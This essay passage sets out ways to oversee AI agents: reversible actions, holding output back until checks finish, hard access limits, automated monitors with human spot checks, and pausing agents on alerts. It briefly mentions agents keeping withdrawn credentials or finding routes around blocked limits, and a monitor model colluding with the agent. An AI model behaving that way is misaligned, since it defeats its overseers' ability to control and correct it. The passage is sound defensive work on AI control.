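Making actions reversible gives a supervisor more time. If an agent works on a separate copy of the code and can't delete the original, she can find a mistake an hour later and throw the copy away. Carlucci and colleagues suggest slowing the agent down or holding back its output whenever it gets ahead of the people and monitors checking it. If checks take 30 minutes, the output has to wait at least that long. Reversal works well for files but not for an email, a payment or an intrusion into another company's computers, and repairs can introduce new faults. Reversibility also loses its value once other systems have used the result.

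Some limits work without anyone's attention. A company can give an agent no access to outside networks, a fixed budget, or permission to write only in one folder. These limits come closest to the automatic interlocks of a chemical plant, and they are the best protection against irreversible actions. They work as well for thirty agents as for one. But as Carlucci and colleagues describe, an agent may keep an old credential after the company has withdrawn its permission, or find another route when a limit blocks it. Someone should test the limits after every model update, because a limit that contained an earlier model may not contain a more capable one.

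The remaining actions are ones that a company wants to allow but that sometimes go wrong. Automated monitors are the only practical way to check these at high volume, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted commands than people did. But a monitor built from a similar AI model may share the agent's blind spots, and the public documents describe collusion between the two as a risk. A person should therefore also read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor passed, and see the agent's actual commands as well as a summary.

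When the monitor alerts the supervisor, it should also pause the agent at a point where stopping does no damage, such as between two file changes. If she takes 15 minutes to answer, the work is delayed, but the agent can't make the problem worse in the meantime.
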